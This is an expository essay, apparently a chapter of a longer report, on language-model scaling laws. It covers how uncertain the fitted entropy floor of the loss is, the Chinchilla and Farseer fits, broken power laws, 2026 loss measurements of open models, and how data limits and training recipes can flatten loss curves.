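At a billion parameters, the losses predicted by the original fit and the refit differ by less than 0.001 nats. At Chinchilla's size they still differ by less than 3%, but the reducible loss is 0.23 nats in the original fit and only 0.16 in the refit. In this case the refit is clearly better statistically, but it is harder to tell how far the floor could still move without making the fit noticeably worse.

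### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

A curve that heads steeply towards a high floor can look almost the same, over a limited range, as one that heads more gently towards a low floor. Take two made-up laws, with $C$ as compute measured in multiples of the smallest run:

$$L_1 = 1.8 + \frac{1.2}{C^{0.18}}, \qquad L_2 = 1.7 + \frac{1.29}{C^{0.156}}.$$

| Compute | Loss under $L_1$ | Loss under $L_2$ |
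|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.990 |
| 10 | 2.593 | 2.601 |
| 100 | 2.324 | 2.329 |
| 1,000 | 2.146 | 2.139 |
| 1 million | 1.900 | 1.849 |
| Unlimited | 1.800 | 1.700 |

Suppose a laboratory can train models over a thousandfold range of compute, a little wider than the range in one of the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. In the first four rows, the losses predicted by the two laws never differ by more than 0.01 nats, which is about the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart. Yet the floors differ by 0.1 nats, and the reducible loss of the largest run is 0.35 nats under one law and 0.44 under the other. Even with a thousand times more compute than the largest run, the predicted losses would differ by only 0.05 nats.

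A little calculus shows why this happens. Write the law as $L = E + a\,x^{-\gamma}$, where $x$ is compute relative to the middle of the measured range and $a$ is the reducible loss there. Now raise the floor by a small amount $\delta$, lower $a$ by $\delta$, and raise the exponent $\gamma$ by $\gamma\delta/a$. To first order in $\delta$, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \delta\left[1 - (1+u)e^{-u}\right] \approx \frac{\delta u^2}{2}, \qquad u = \gamma\ln x.$$

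In the middle of the range, both $u$ and the change in loss are zero. With an exponent of 0.18, a run with ten times more or less compute than the middle has $u = \pm 0.41$, and only about a tenth of the change in the floor shows up in its loss. Detecting a change of 0.1 nats in the floor therefore requires resolving loss differences of about 0.01 nats. More runs within the same range help only by averaging out noise. Widening the range helps faster, because the change in loss grows roughly with the square of $u$.

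The coefficients and exponents also compensate for each other, which is why the standard error on $B$ in the refit is so large. Raising $\beta$ by 0.02 and multiplying $B$ by 1.66 leaves the data term at 100 billion tokens unchanged. The floor has a much smaller standard error, 0.03 nats, so two standard errors either way cover roughly 1.76 to 1.88. That interval accounts for the trade-off, because Besiroglu and colleagues let all five numbers vary each time they resampled the data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

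### What happens when the formula changes

Leaving out the constant changes the fit much more than lowering it by 0.1 nats. A pure power law fits the first four losses under $L_1$ only to within about 0.05 nats, five times the largest gap between $L_1$ and $L_2$. Its best exponent is also about 0.05, far below the 0.18 used to generate the losses, because a pure power law is a straight line on log-log axes and needs a shallow slope to follow a flattening curve.

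The same thing happens with real models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. That difference is hard to explain only by the flexibility that any extra constant adds to a fit, though six points are few for a formula with three fitted numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that leaving out the constant also distorted the shallow exponent, 0.07, that Henighan and colleagues reported for loss against model size in language.

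Subtracting a floor first and fitting a straight line to the remaining loss does not avoid this problem. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this method requires an extremely accurate floor, particularly for the largest models, and that usually the only way to get one is to fit the curve. In the made-up example, subtracting 1.7 when the floor is 1.8 would raise the largest run's apparent reducible loss by almost a third.

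Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted the Chinchilla formula to the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, and got the same floor, 1.8172. They then fitted a separate curve of loss against the amount of training data for each model size, each with its own constant and exponent. The average squared error fell to about a sixth. So many extra parameters would improve any fit, but the exponents varied, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla formula requires the same exponent for all model sizes. Statistical methods that assume no particular formula also predicted held-out runs better, with nearly half the squared error. If the exponent does depend on model size, the standard error of 0.03 nats understates the uncertainty about the floor.

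A formula called Farseer lets the exponent vary with model size, and for program code it has led to a floor of zero. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. They fitted the Chinchilla formula and Farseer to the same losses:

$$L_{\text{Chinchilla}} = 0.2193 + \frac{534.374}{N^{0.4853}} + \frac{76.0743}{D^{0.2983}},$$

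$$L_{\text{Farseer}} = e^{-0.0047N^{0.239}-0.8188} + e^{62.8936N^{-0.0614}-14.0414}\,D^{-\exp(-0.0209N^{0.1943}-0.1826)}.$$

In Farseer, the first term is the loss that a model of a given size would reach with unlimited data. It is about 0.18 nats per token at 3.8 billion parameters and 0.01 at a trillion, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as models grow. Farseer and the Chinchilla formula both fit the measured losses closely, with average errors of 0.82% and 1.03%, but they imply very different limits.

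Luo and colleagues then trained three models with more compute than the runs in the fit. The Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss for all three, by 1.7% to 3.5%, while the Farseer errors were between 0.1% and 1.0%. The best model had a loss of 0.254 nats, already near the supposed floor of 0.219, which is a reason to suspect that the floor is too high. Luo and colleagues go further and suggest that performance may have no theoretical ceiling.

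The Farseer limit is a poor guide to the entropy of code, because programmers, like other writers, make choices that nobody could fully predict. Also, if model size grows while the data stays fixed, the formula's first term disappears, the exponent on $D$ goes to zero, and the predicted loss approaches $e^{-14.04}$, or less than a millionth of a nat. An infinitely large model would then predict code almost perfectly after seeing hardly any, which is absurd. Farseer may well still be the better tool for planning training runs close to the range of the data it was fitted to.

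### Does the constant measure the entropy of text?

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". But they define the best predictor $f^*$ for contexts ranging from no tokens to the longest sequence the model can take in. Even a perfect fit would give an average over those contexts, including the start of each sequence, where there are few or no earlier tokens to predict from. Henighan and colleagues stated a condition for their own constants, that a transformer would have to model the data exactly given unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute.

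*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (Barnett, 2023), by Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, relies on this reading of the constant to predict when AI could transform the economy. In this method, the amount of text an ideal judge would need to tell a model's writing from the human original is roughly inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which is the loss above $E$. Barnett reasoned that a model whose scientific papers no judge could tell from real ones would have to be competent at science. The amount of text needed depends heavily on $E$. For Chinchilla, it is about 45% greater under the refit, which Barnett later co-wrote, than under the original Chinchilla fit.

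A reader objected in the comments that the irreducible part of the loss is not necessarily related to the entropy of text. The reader argued that it is the loss one architecture would reach in the limit with one training method and one dataset, and that other architectures and training methods would have scaling laws with different constants. The reader also doubted that a constant from random internet text applies to scientific papers, since loss varies by kind of text.

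Barnett accepted the description but argued that the two readings converge. One can define the entropy as the limit of the loss as predictors of the text become more powerful, and a scaling law takes a similar limit. If the models in the family can represent a wide enough range of predictors, $E$ should be the entropy of whatever text they are predicting. Barnett conceded that nobody could be sure real models would converge on the entropy of English, and that their limited context window was a reason to think they would not. Barnett added that the conclusion about scientific papers did not depend on the Chinchilla numbers in particular, and that better data on that kind of text could replace them.

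The reader is right about what the fit measures, and Barnett is right about when that would equal the entropy, so they disagree only about whether those conditions hold. Fits to small models show how far the conditions can be from holding. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens on educational web pages. Their Chinchilla-type fit gave a floor of 2.80 nats per token. In the same work, they took the smallest constant from another set of fits, 3.18, as a rough proxy for the entropy of the same collection of pages. The constants differ because the models and the fits differ, not because the text became less predictable.

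Such proxies can still be useful for comparisons. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, and on text that small transformers had generated. The proxies were 5.40 for the first and between 3.81 and 4.04 for the second, so text with richer structure had a lower floor, as one would expect. For the simplest artificial text, a researcher could also calculate the entropy from the rule that produced it and check the fit against that value. They note that this is impossible for natural language, which has no known generating rule. In their view, the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, which would mean that even a perfect fit has no independent value to match.

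If $E$ is a property of the text, changing the architecture should change only how quickly the loss approaches $E$. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained three kinds of model on identical data: a transformer, which can access each earlier token directly; a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary forward from token to token; and a hybrid in which three of every four layers were recurrent. They trained each kind at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and each size on five amounts of data, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

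Merrill and colleagues first fitted all five numbers in the Chinchilla formula. The curves explained at least 99.8% of the variation in loss for every architecture, but the confidence intervals for the individual numbers were wide and largely overlapped across architectures, as one would expect from the trade-off between floor and exponent. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for all three architectures and fitted only $E$, $A$ and $B$. The one clear difference was in the data coefficient, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that did not overlap. The floors showed no conclusive difference.

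This is consistent with the architectures sharing a floor and the hybrid learning more from each token, but it supports that only weakly, because failing to detect a difference does not show that the floors are equal. The tighter intervals also depend on setting the common exponent to 0.22, and a different value would have moved the floors.

Accurate predictions of larger models' losses don't pin down the floor either. Merrill and colleagues used their fitted laws to predict the losses of the full-sized Olmo models. The error was under 0.3% for two models with 7 billion parameters. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, trained with roughly a thousand times the compute of the largest run in the fit, they predicted 2.05 nats and measured 2.02. That is impressive accuracy for such a large extrapolation, especially since the large runs used a different learning-rate schedule (the plan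 for how strongly each training step adjusts the model). But the 0.03-nat error is more than half the gap that opens between the made-up laws $L_1$ and $L_2$ after a thousandfold extrapolation, and those laws have floors 0.1 nats apart.

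## When would the flattening show, and how close are today's models?

If the fitted floor can move by 0.1 nats without spoiling the fit, nobody can say exactly when the loss curve will flatten. A more basic difficulty is that a power law with a constant added has no point where it changes from steep to flat.

### Why the bend has no date

Write the loss as $L(C) = E + R(C)$, where the reducible loss $R(C) = aC^{-b}$ falls as a power of training compute. Since $E$ does not change, the log-log slope is

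$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} = \frac{C}{L}\cdot\frac{dR}{dC} = \frac{C}{E+R}\cdot\left(-b\,aC^{-b-1}\right) = -b\,\frac{R}{E+R}.$$

The slope shrinks in step with the reducible share of the loss, $R/(E+R)$. To see how fast that happens, let $C_h$ be the compute at which $R$ equals $E$, so that half the loss is reducible. Then

$$\frac{R}{E+R} = \frac{1}{1+(C/C_h)^{b}}.$$

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the share follows a stretched S-shaped curve. For it to fall from 90% to 10%, $(C/C_h)^b$ has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so compute has to rise by a factor of $81^{1/b}$. The original Chinchilla fit implies that $b$ is about 0.155 when developers divide their compute well between model size and data, so that fall requires about two trillion times more compute. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies an exponent of 0.178, which reduces the factor to about 50 billion.

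The slope changes fastest at $C_h$, which is about $1.3\times10^{18}$ FLOP under the original fit and $6\times10^{17}$ under the refit. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the smallest model in the Chinchilla experiments, with the least data, would have needed about $2\times10^{18}$ FLOP. If either fit is right, the sharpest part of the bend lies below the smallest run. (Kaplan and colleagues drew a straight line through the same region, so not everyone's data showed it.)

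Putting a date on the flattening requires a threshold, such as the point where the slope is half what it was at $10^{21}$ FLOP. Reaching that point takes about 250 times more compute under the original fit and about 100 times more under the refit.

### The Chinchilla law at larger scales

The exponent 0.155 comes from combining the two power laws in the Chinchilla formula. A developer with compute $C$ chooses the model size $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ to minimise $A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$, subject to $6ND = C$. At the best choice, moving a little compute from size to data no longer helps, which requires

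$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, and both fall as $C^{-b}$ with

$$b = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Training with this split is called compute-optimal. The table gives the loss for compute-optimal models under both fits, using the unrounded coefficients.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Fit | Loss (nats per token) | Reducible share | Log-log slope |
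|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | Original | 2.30 | 26% | −0.041 |
| $10^{21}$ | Refit | 2.31 | 21% | −0.038 |
| $10^{24}$ | Original | 1.90 | 11% | −0.017 |
| $10^{24}$ | Refit | 1.96 | 7% | −0.013 |
| $10^{27}$ | Original | 1.76 | 4% | −0.006 |
| $10^{27}$ | Refit | 1.86 | 2% | −0.004 |

The rounded coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published give losses of 2.33, 1.91 and 1.77, slightly higher than the unrounded coefficients do. The reducible shares become 27%, 12% and 4%, and the slopes become −0.042, −0.018 and −0.007.

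Only the rows for $10^{21}$ FLOP lie within the range of the experiments. The version of the Chinchilla dataset in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) has 217 runs below that level. Even a run that combined the largest model (16 billion parameters) with the most data (500 billion tokens) would have used less than $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The compute in the $10^{24}$ rows is at least 20 times that amount, and in the $10^{27}$ rows at least 20,000 times.

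The Chinchilla model used about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, close to the middle of the table. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. This was good evidence for training smaller models on more data, but it hardly tested the height of the entropy floor.

Under the original fit, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.18 nats starting from $10^{21}$ FLOP, by 0.06 from $10^{24}$ and by 0.02 from $10^{27}$. The gains shrink even though each tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

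A straight-line forecast leaves out the flattening, so over a long range it would be much too low. A line on log-log axes through the original fit's losses at $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP reaches 1.57 nats at $10^{27}$, which is below the fit's own floor. Over a short range the error is small. The tangent to the fitted curve at $10^{21}$, extended to $10^{22}$ FLOP, gives 2.09 nats, while the fit gives 2.11. A laboratory could probably measure that difference if it kept its data, architecture and training method fixed, but few do so from one generation of models to the next.

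### Two forecasts from 2020

Kaplan and colleagues based their guess at the entropy of text on the point where their trends would have to break down. They had found that efficient training should spend most extra compute on larger models, with data growing only as $C^{0.26}$, but preventing overfitting (learning the quirks of the training set) would require data to grow as $C^{0.54}$. With data growing so slowly, their data trend implied that the loss could fall no faster than about $C^{-0.03}$, while their compute trend predicted that it would fall as $C^{-0.05}$. Eventually the compute trend would predict a lower loss than the data trend allowed.

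The two trends met at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, or roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP. The model at that point would have about a trillion parameters, a trillion training tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that such a model would have extracted all the reliable information in the text. If so, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy, and the loss would level off at or before that amount of compute.

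*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* warns that its numbers for the crossing could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. The paper gives two expressions for the data that efficient training uses, $2\times10^{10}\,C^{0.27}$ and $4\times10^{10}\,C^{0.26}$ tokens, with $C$ in petaflop/s-days. Combined with the paper's published trends, the first puts the crossing at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.67 nats, and the second at about 110,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.49 nats, a tenfold difference in compute.

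The conjecture's premise also no longer holds. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow about as fast as model size, or roughly as $C^{0.5}$. That is close to the rate Kaplan and colleagues thought necessary to prevent overfitting, so the contradiction mostly disappears. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 doesn't confirm the conjecture's 1.7, because the two numbers come from different text, different tokenizers and unrelated arguments.

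The other forecast came from a forum discussion about GPT-3. One participant asked how much compute it would take to halve the model's loss, on the guess that people predict text about twice as well as GPT-3 did. The participant read a trend off a chart in the GPT-3 paper:

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048},$$

again with $C$ in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. To reach 0.86, the law requires 2.2 million times more compute, or about $7\times10^{29}$ FLOP. The participant estimated that this would arrive around 2027 if the compute of the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months. If one waited instead for the cost to fall to a billion dollars, at the rate that hardware and algorithms were improving, it would be 2038.

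Shlegeris and colleagues later found that GPT-3 was already much better than people at next-token prediction, so the guess about people was wrong. The larger problem is that the forecast leaves out the floor. At 4.3 characters per token, 0.86 nats per token is about 0.29 bits per character, which is about half of either Chinchilla floor on the same rough conversion. If the true floor is anywhere near those estimates, no amount of compute would halve GPT-3's loss.

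### Measured losses in 2026

The best recent measurements come from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who in November 2026 reported the losses of large open models on new web text. They took pages from the August 2026 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept long English prose that mentioned a date between June and August. They allowed only one document per group of websites, which left 96 passages. They gave each model at most 1,024 tokens of a passage and used the first 64 only as context.

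All the models are base models, which have been pretrained on text but not tuned further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested most of them on passages from C4, a collection of web text from 2019.

| Base model | C4 (nats per byte) | August 2026 text (nats per byte) | August 2026 text (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.479 | 0.395 | 0.570 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.451 | 0.385 | 0.555 |
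| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.442 | 0.374 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.430 | 0.366 | 0.527 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.417 | 0.353 | 0.509 |
| Kimi-K2 | not measured | 0.340 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not measured | 0.334 | 0.481 |

These losses are upper estimates of the entropy of the text, and they already rule out some earlier guesses at the floor. Using much smaller models, De Giuli fitted limits of between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character for web text from C4. GLM-4.5 scores 0.60 bits per byte on the same collection, even with limited context. The passages differ, and a model may have memorised parts of a web collection from 2019, but a gap this large suggests that those limits reflected the small models more than the text.

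Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the floor for the August 2026 passages. They fitted the losses of 28 groups of smaller models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Each family had its own law for the reducible loss, but all five shared one floor. The best-fit estimate of that floor was 0.317 nats per byte.

To find out how much the floor could vary, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fixed it at other values, refitted everything else and kept the floors whose squared error was at most about 26% above the minimum. Those floors ran from 0.260 to 0.352 nats per byte. Two existing models already have measured losses below the top of that range, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.334 and Kimi-K2 at 0.340, so the researchers cut the range off at 0.334.

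Without luck or memorisation, no model can achieve a loss below the true floor, so a fitted floor above a measured loss must be wrong. Luck probably explains little here because the fitted floor and the measured losses come from the same 96 passages, and unusually easy passages would have lowered both. Memorisation is harder to exclude, since a new page can contain old quotations and boilerplate. Even so, the simplest explanation is that the smaller models' losses didn't constrain the floor enough to rule out impossible values.

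Capping the range corrects only its upper end. No measurement can correct the lower end, because a loss of 0.334 is compatible with any floor below it. The 0.260 figure depends entirely on the assumed formula, and the range's nominal 95% confidence level assumes independent errors of equal size. For that reason, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the result as a sensitivity range.

The same thing happened with C4. The best-fitting floor was 0.385 nats per byte, with a range of 0.320 to 0.425, but GLM-4.5 had already reached a loss of 0.417, which is below the top of that range.

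DeepSeek-V4-Pro's distance from the floor depends on which of the remaining floor values one picks. About 5% of its loss is reducible if the floor is 0.317, the best-fitting value, 22% if it is 0.260, and none if it is at the cap. In the Chinchilla table, reducible shares from 22% down to zero correspond to compute from a little past $10^{21}$ FLOP to far beyond $10^{27}$. This comparison is loose because the laws describe different text, but the measurements clearly do not settle whether a fifth of the best open models' loss is still reducible or almost none.

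Estimates of recent progress are just as sensitive to the floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss is 16% below that of Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. That improvement removed almost four fifths of the older model's reducible loss if the floor is 0.317, but less than half if it is 0.260.

The uncertainty also affects practical forecasts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the size at which two separately trained models, with their predictions combined, would beat one model twice as large trained on the same data. For the Pythia family, their estimate ranged from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model, depending only on which floor they chose within the capped range.

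The losses in the table cannot show a bend either, because the models differ in data, architecture and tokenizer as well as in compute, and so do not lie on one scaling curve. DeepSeek-V3.1 shares its early training with DeepSeek-V3 but has a higher loss on both collections. The models' order can also change with the test. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues limited the context to 512 bytes in another part of the study, Kimi-K2 had a lower loss (0.638 bits per byte) than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.682).

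All these numbers apply to passages of about a thousand tokens, and longer context may lower the floor. The measurements also cover only models whose weights anyone can download, and the leading closed models may have lower losses.

### What laboratories have reported about their loss trends

The companies with the largest models can best detect a bend in the loss curve, because they can train a series of models with one method and measure the loss of each. Their public remarks are mostly about how predictable the loss is. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model released in 2025, quotes the team as saying that test loss scales predictably and that "lower test loss means greater intelligence" in ways that are hard to pin down. Marin, a project that trains open models, reported in 2026 that the scaling law for its Delphi models extrapolated 300 times past the fit.

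Loss can be predictable even if it doesn't keep falling at the same rate. With the right formula, a forecaster can predict a curve with a floor as well as a straight line, so these remarks are compatible with the flattening in the Chinchilla table.

The GPT-4.5 team also described each whole version number of GPT as a hundredfold increment. If that refers to compute, the Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much a whole generation would lower the loss. Starting from $10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundredfold increase lowers the total loss by 5.5% under the original fit and 4.1% under the refit, and removes just over half of the reducible loss. A team could therefore confirm its forecast and consider the result a large improvement even though the total loss fell only slightly.

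Spending decisions are at best indirect evidence of flattening. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's decision to put more into post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, because the marginal returns were better there. OpenAI could not yet scale post-training to the level of GPT-4.5's compute, and trying to do so on such a large model would have left it short of time and of compute for experiments.

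We would expect better returns from post-training if pretraining were flattening, but also if post-training were new and still had easy gains left, whatever the loss curve was doing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* presents the two as complementary, with pretraining providing a stronger foundation for models that reason. Successive product releases also don't move steadily along a loss curve, since GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor.

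### Breaks that earlier data cannot reveal

A loss that has followed its forecast so far may still depart from it, and some departures give no warning. The standard treatment is by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who describe scaling curves as several power laws joined end to end. With one join, or break, and leaving out the constant that they also include, their formula is

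$$y = k\,x^{-c_0}\left[1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right]^{-c_1 f}.$$

Here $x$ might be compute or the amount of data. Well before the break at $d$, the bracket is close to one and the log-log slope is $-c_0$; well after it, the slope is $-(c_0+c_1)$. The number $f$ controls how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner.

The entropy floor is a special case of this formula. Setting $c_0 = b$, $c_1 = -b$ and $f = 1/b$ gives

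$$y = k\,x^{-b}\left[1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{b}\right] = k\,x^{-b} + k\,d^{-b},$$

which is a power law plus a constant. With the exponents from the two Chinchilla fits, $f$ is about 6, so this is an extremely gradual break. Its effects show up long before $d$. At a tenth of the way to the break, the second term in the bracket is already about 0.7, compared with 1 at the break itself.

For a sharp break, with $f = 0.1$, the same term is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, halfway to $d$. A tenth of the way there, it is $10^{-10}$, which no experiment could detect. Models trained well short of a sharp break therefore have practically the same losses as they would without the break.

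Caballero and colleagues tested this limit on a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. They trained it on datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The curve had a break at around 415 examples, where the error began to fall much more steeply. Their formula predicted the later part of the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, and the fit still had to include points with at least 415 examples, almost exactly at the break.

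In that experiment, learning sped up after the break. The argument applies equally to a sudden flattening, or to a loss trend that steepens again after years of diminishing returns. Caballero and colleagues conclude that if a sharp enough break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no existing method can extrapolate past it.

Addition is a narrow task with a definite answer, and the loss on ordinary text seems to be more predictable. Caballero and colleagues also compared formulas on the losses of five language models, with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, as training data increased. A pure power law missed the held-out losses by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a constant reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 22. Also allowing for a break reduced the error further in four of the five cases, but always by less than half.

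The losses of these models did bend, and a constant described most of the bend. Because each model had a fixed size, that constant reflected the lowest loss a model of that size could reach, even with unlimited data, rather than the entropy floor. A gentle bend in a loss curve can mean either that the model is nearing the limit of its capacity or that the text has little predictable structure left to learn.

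Varying more than one quantity at a time helps separate these causes. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the broken power law to several dimensions, such as model size and data, and reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than other formulas. It argues for including more variables on the grounds that knowing more about a training run can never make its result less predictable on average. The limit that Caballero and colleagues found still applies, because a sharp break beyond the largest run leaves as little trace in several dimensions as in one.

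## What else could flatten the loss curve?

Under the Chinchilla formula, $L = E + A/N^\alpha + B/D^\beta$, the loss can level off above the floor in two ways. If a developer keeps enlarging the model but has a fixed amount of text, the last term stops shrinking and the loss levels off at $E + B/D^\beta$. If the text keeps growing but the model doesn't, the loss levels off at $E + A/N^\alpha$. On a chart of loss against compute, either plateau looks just like the loss approaching the entropy of the text.

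### Running out of fresh text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. To imitate a future with plenty of compute and little text, they trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web pages. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters would train on 6 billion tokens.

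The researchers began with the standard recipe of training a bigger model and passing over the text several times. Both steps soon stopped helping. After too many passes, the models overfit and their loss on held-out pages rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. The best loss they could get was 3.75 nats per token.

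Anyone who saw only those runs might have taken 3.75 for the floor, but three changes of recipe lowered it. The first was much stronger weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters small. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, bigger models were better again, and the losses fitted

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The second change was to train several models separately and average their outputs, which is called ensembling. The third was to let both the number of models and their size grow.

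| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Apparent limit (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 |

The last three limits are extrapolations, but the improvement doesn't depend on them. An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17.

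They then repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the limiting losses against the amount of text. For the three recipes they compared, the fits put the loss with unlimited text between 1.89 and 1.96. Each fit rests on only four points, so these numbers are rough. But if they are close, only about half of the 3.75 plateau was entropy.

### What repeated text is worth

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, worked out a scaling law for repeated text. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

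$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. In the third term, a repeated token counts as much as a new one. The last term is an overfitting penalty that grows with each extra pass and is larger for a large model trained on little text. The third term shrinks more slowly with each pass while the penalty keeps growing, so eventually another pass raises the loss. An earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) gave each repetition less value than the one before, so it could describe a plateau but not a rise caused by extra passes.

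Lovelace and colleagues then tested their law's advice. For each compute budget they trained the model size and number of passes that the law recommended, once with ordinary weight decay and once with ten times as much. These are the results for 250 million unique tokens, converted from perplexity:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, ordinary weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
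| $3\times10^{18}$ | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| $5\times10^{18}$ | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| $1\times10^{19}$ | 3.14 | 3.01 |

More than tripling the compute barely lowered the loss with ordinary weight decay, but lowered it by 0.12 nats with strong weight decay. The text and its entropy were the same in both cases, so the training recipe caused the flat curve. Strong weight decay cut the penalty coefficient $P$ by about 70%, but it also raised the loss of models that saw each token only once.

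Whether a model can be too big for its data also seems to depend on the training recipe. Under a formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), every finite collection of text has a best model size, above which the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues saw such a rise with the standard recipe, but it disappeared, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, once they tuned the weight decay for each model size. The two results are compatible because Bryant and Liu say a fit of their formula holds only for one architecture, one kind of training data and one recipe.

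Another way to stretch a collection of text is to have a language model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compares paraphrasing with plain repetition. In its experiments, the total benefit of either kind of extra token levelled off, and sooner for larger models. The paper's fitted law suggests that training for four passes makes sense only for models of around 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should make fewer passes. The experiments used no models above 600 million parameters, so this advice is a considerable extrapolation.

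Developers can also look for better text, not just more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They compared the models on easy benchmark questions because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. Their runs were small, at no more than $10^{19}$ FLOP, but the results suggest that a data shortage is partly a shortage of good data.

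### Small models, short contexts and mismatched text

The loss of a fixed-size model levels off above the entropy floor, even with unlimited fresh text. In the fit by Qin and colleagues, the floor is 1.35 (95% interval 1.0 to 1.6), but a model with 30 million parameters would level off at about 2.9 and one with 600 million at about 2.0. This is common in practice because small models are cheap to run and developers train some of them on thousands of tokens per parameter. If a larger model trained on the same text has a lower loss, the smaller one had not reached the entropy floor.

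A short context also raises the plateau, since more context can make text more predictable. If the average loss is still falling between the middle and the end of the context window, a longer window would probably lower the loss further.

A mismatch between the training text and the test text can also flatten the curve. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) writes the fitted constant as $E_{x\mid p}$, the lowest loss on text $x$ that a model trained on text $p$ can reach with unlimited size and data. Suppose a model trains on web pages that contain few contracts. Its loss on contracts may stop falling because it has learned all it can about contracts from those pages, while its loss on other web pages keeps falling. Adding contracts to the training data would then lower a constant that had looked irreducible.

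Poorly chosen training settings other than weight decay can also flatten the loss curve. In September 2026 the AI company Magic described a training recipe that matched the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), both models score 0.202 bits per byte on private program code. Magic then used ten times more compute and reached 0.194. So DeepSeek's loss was above the floor for that code, and how close a model can get with a given amount of compute depends heavily on how its developers train it.

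### Does only one part of the loss scale?

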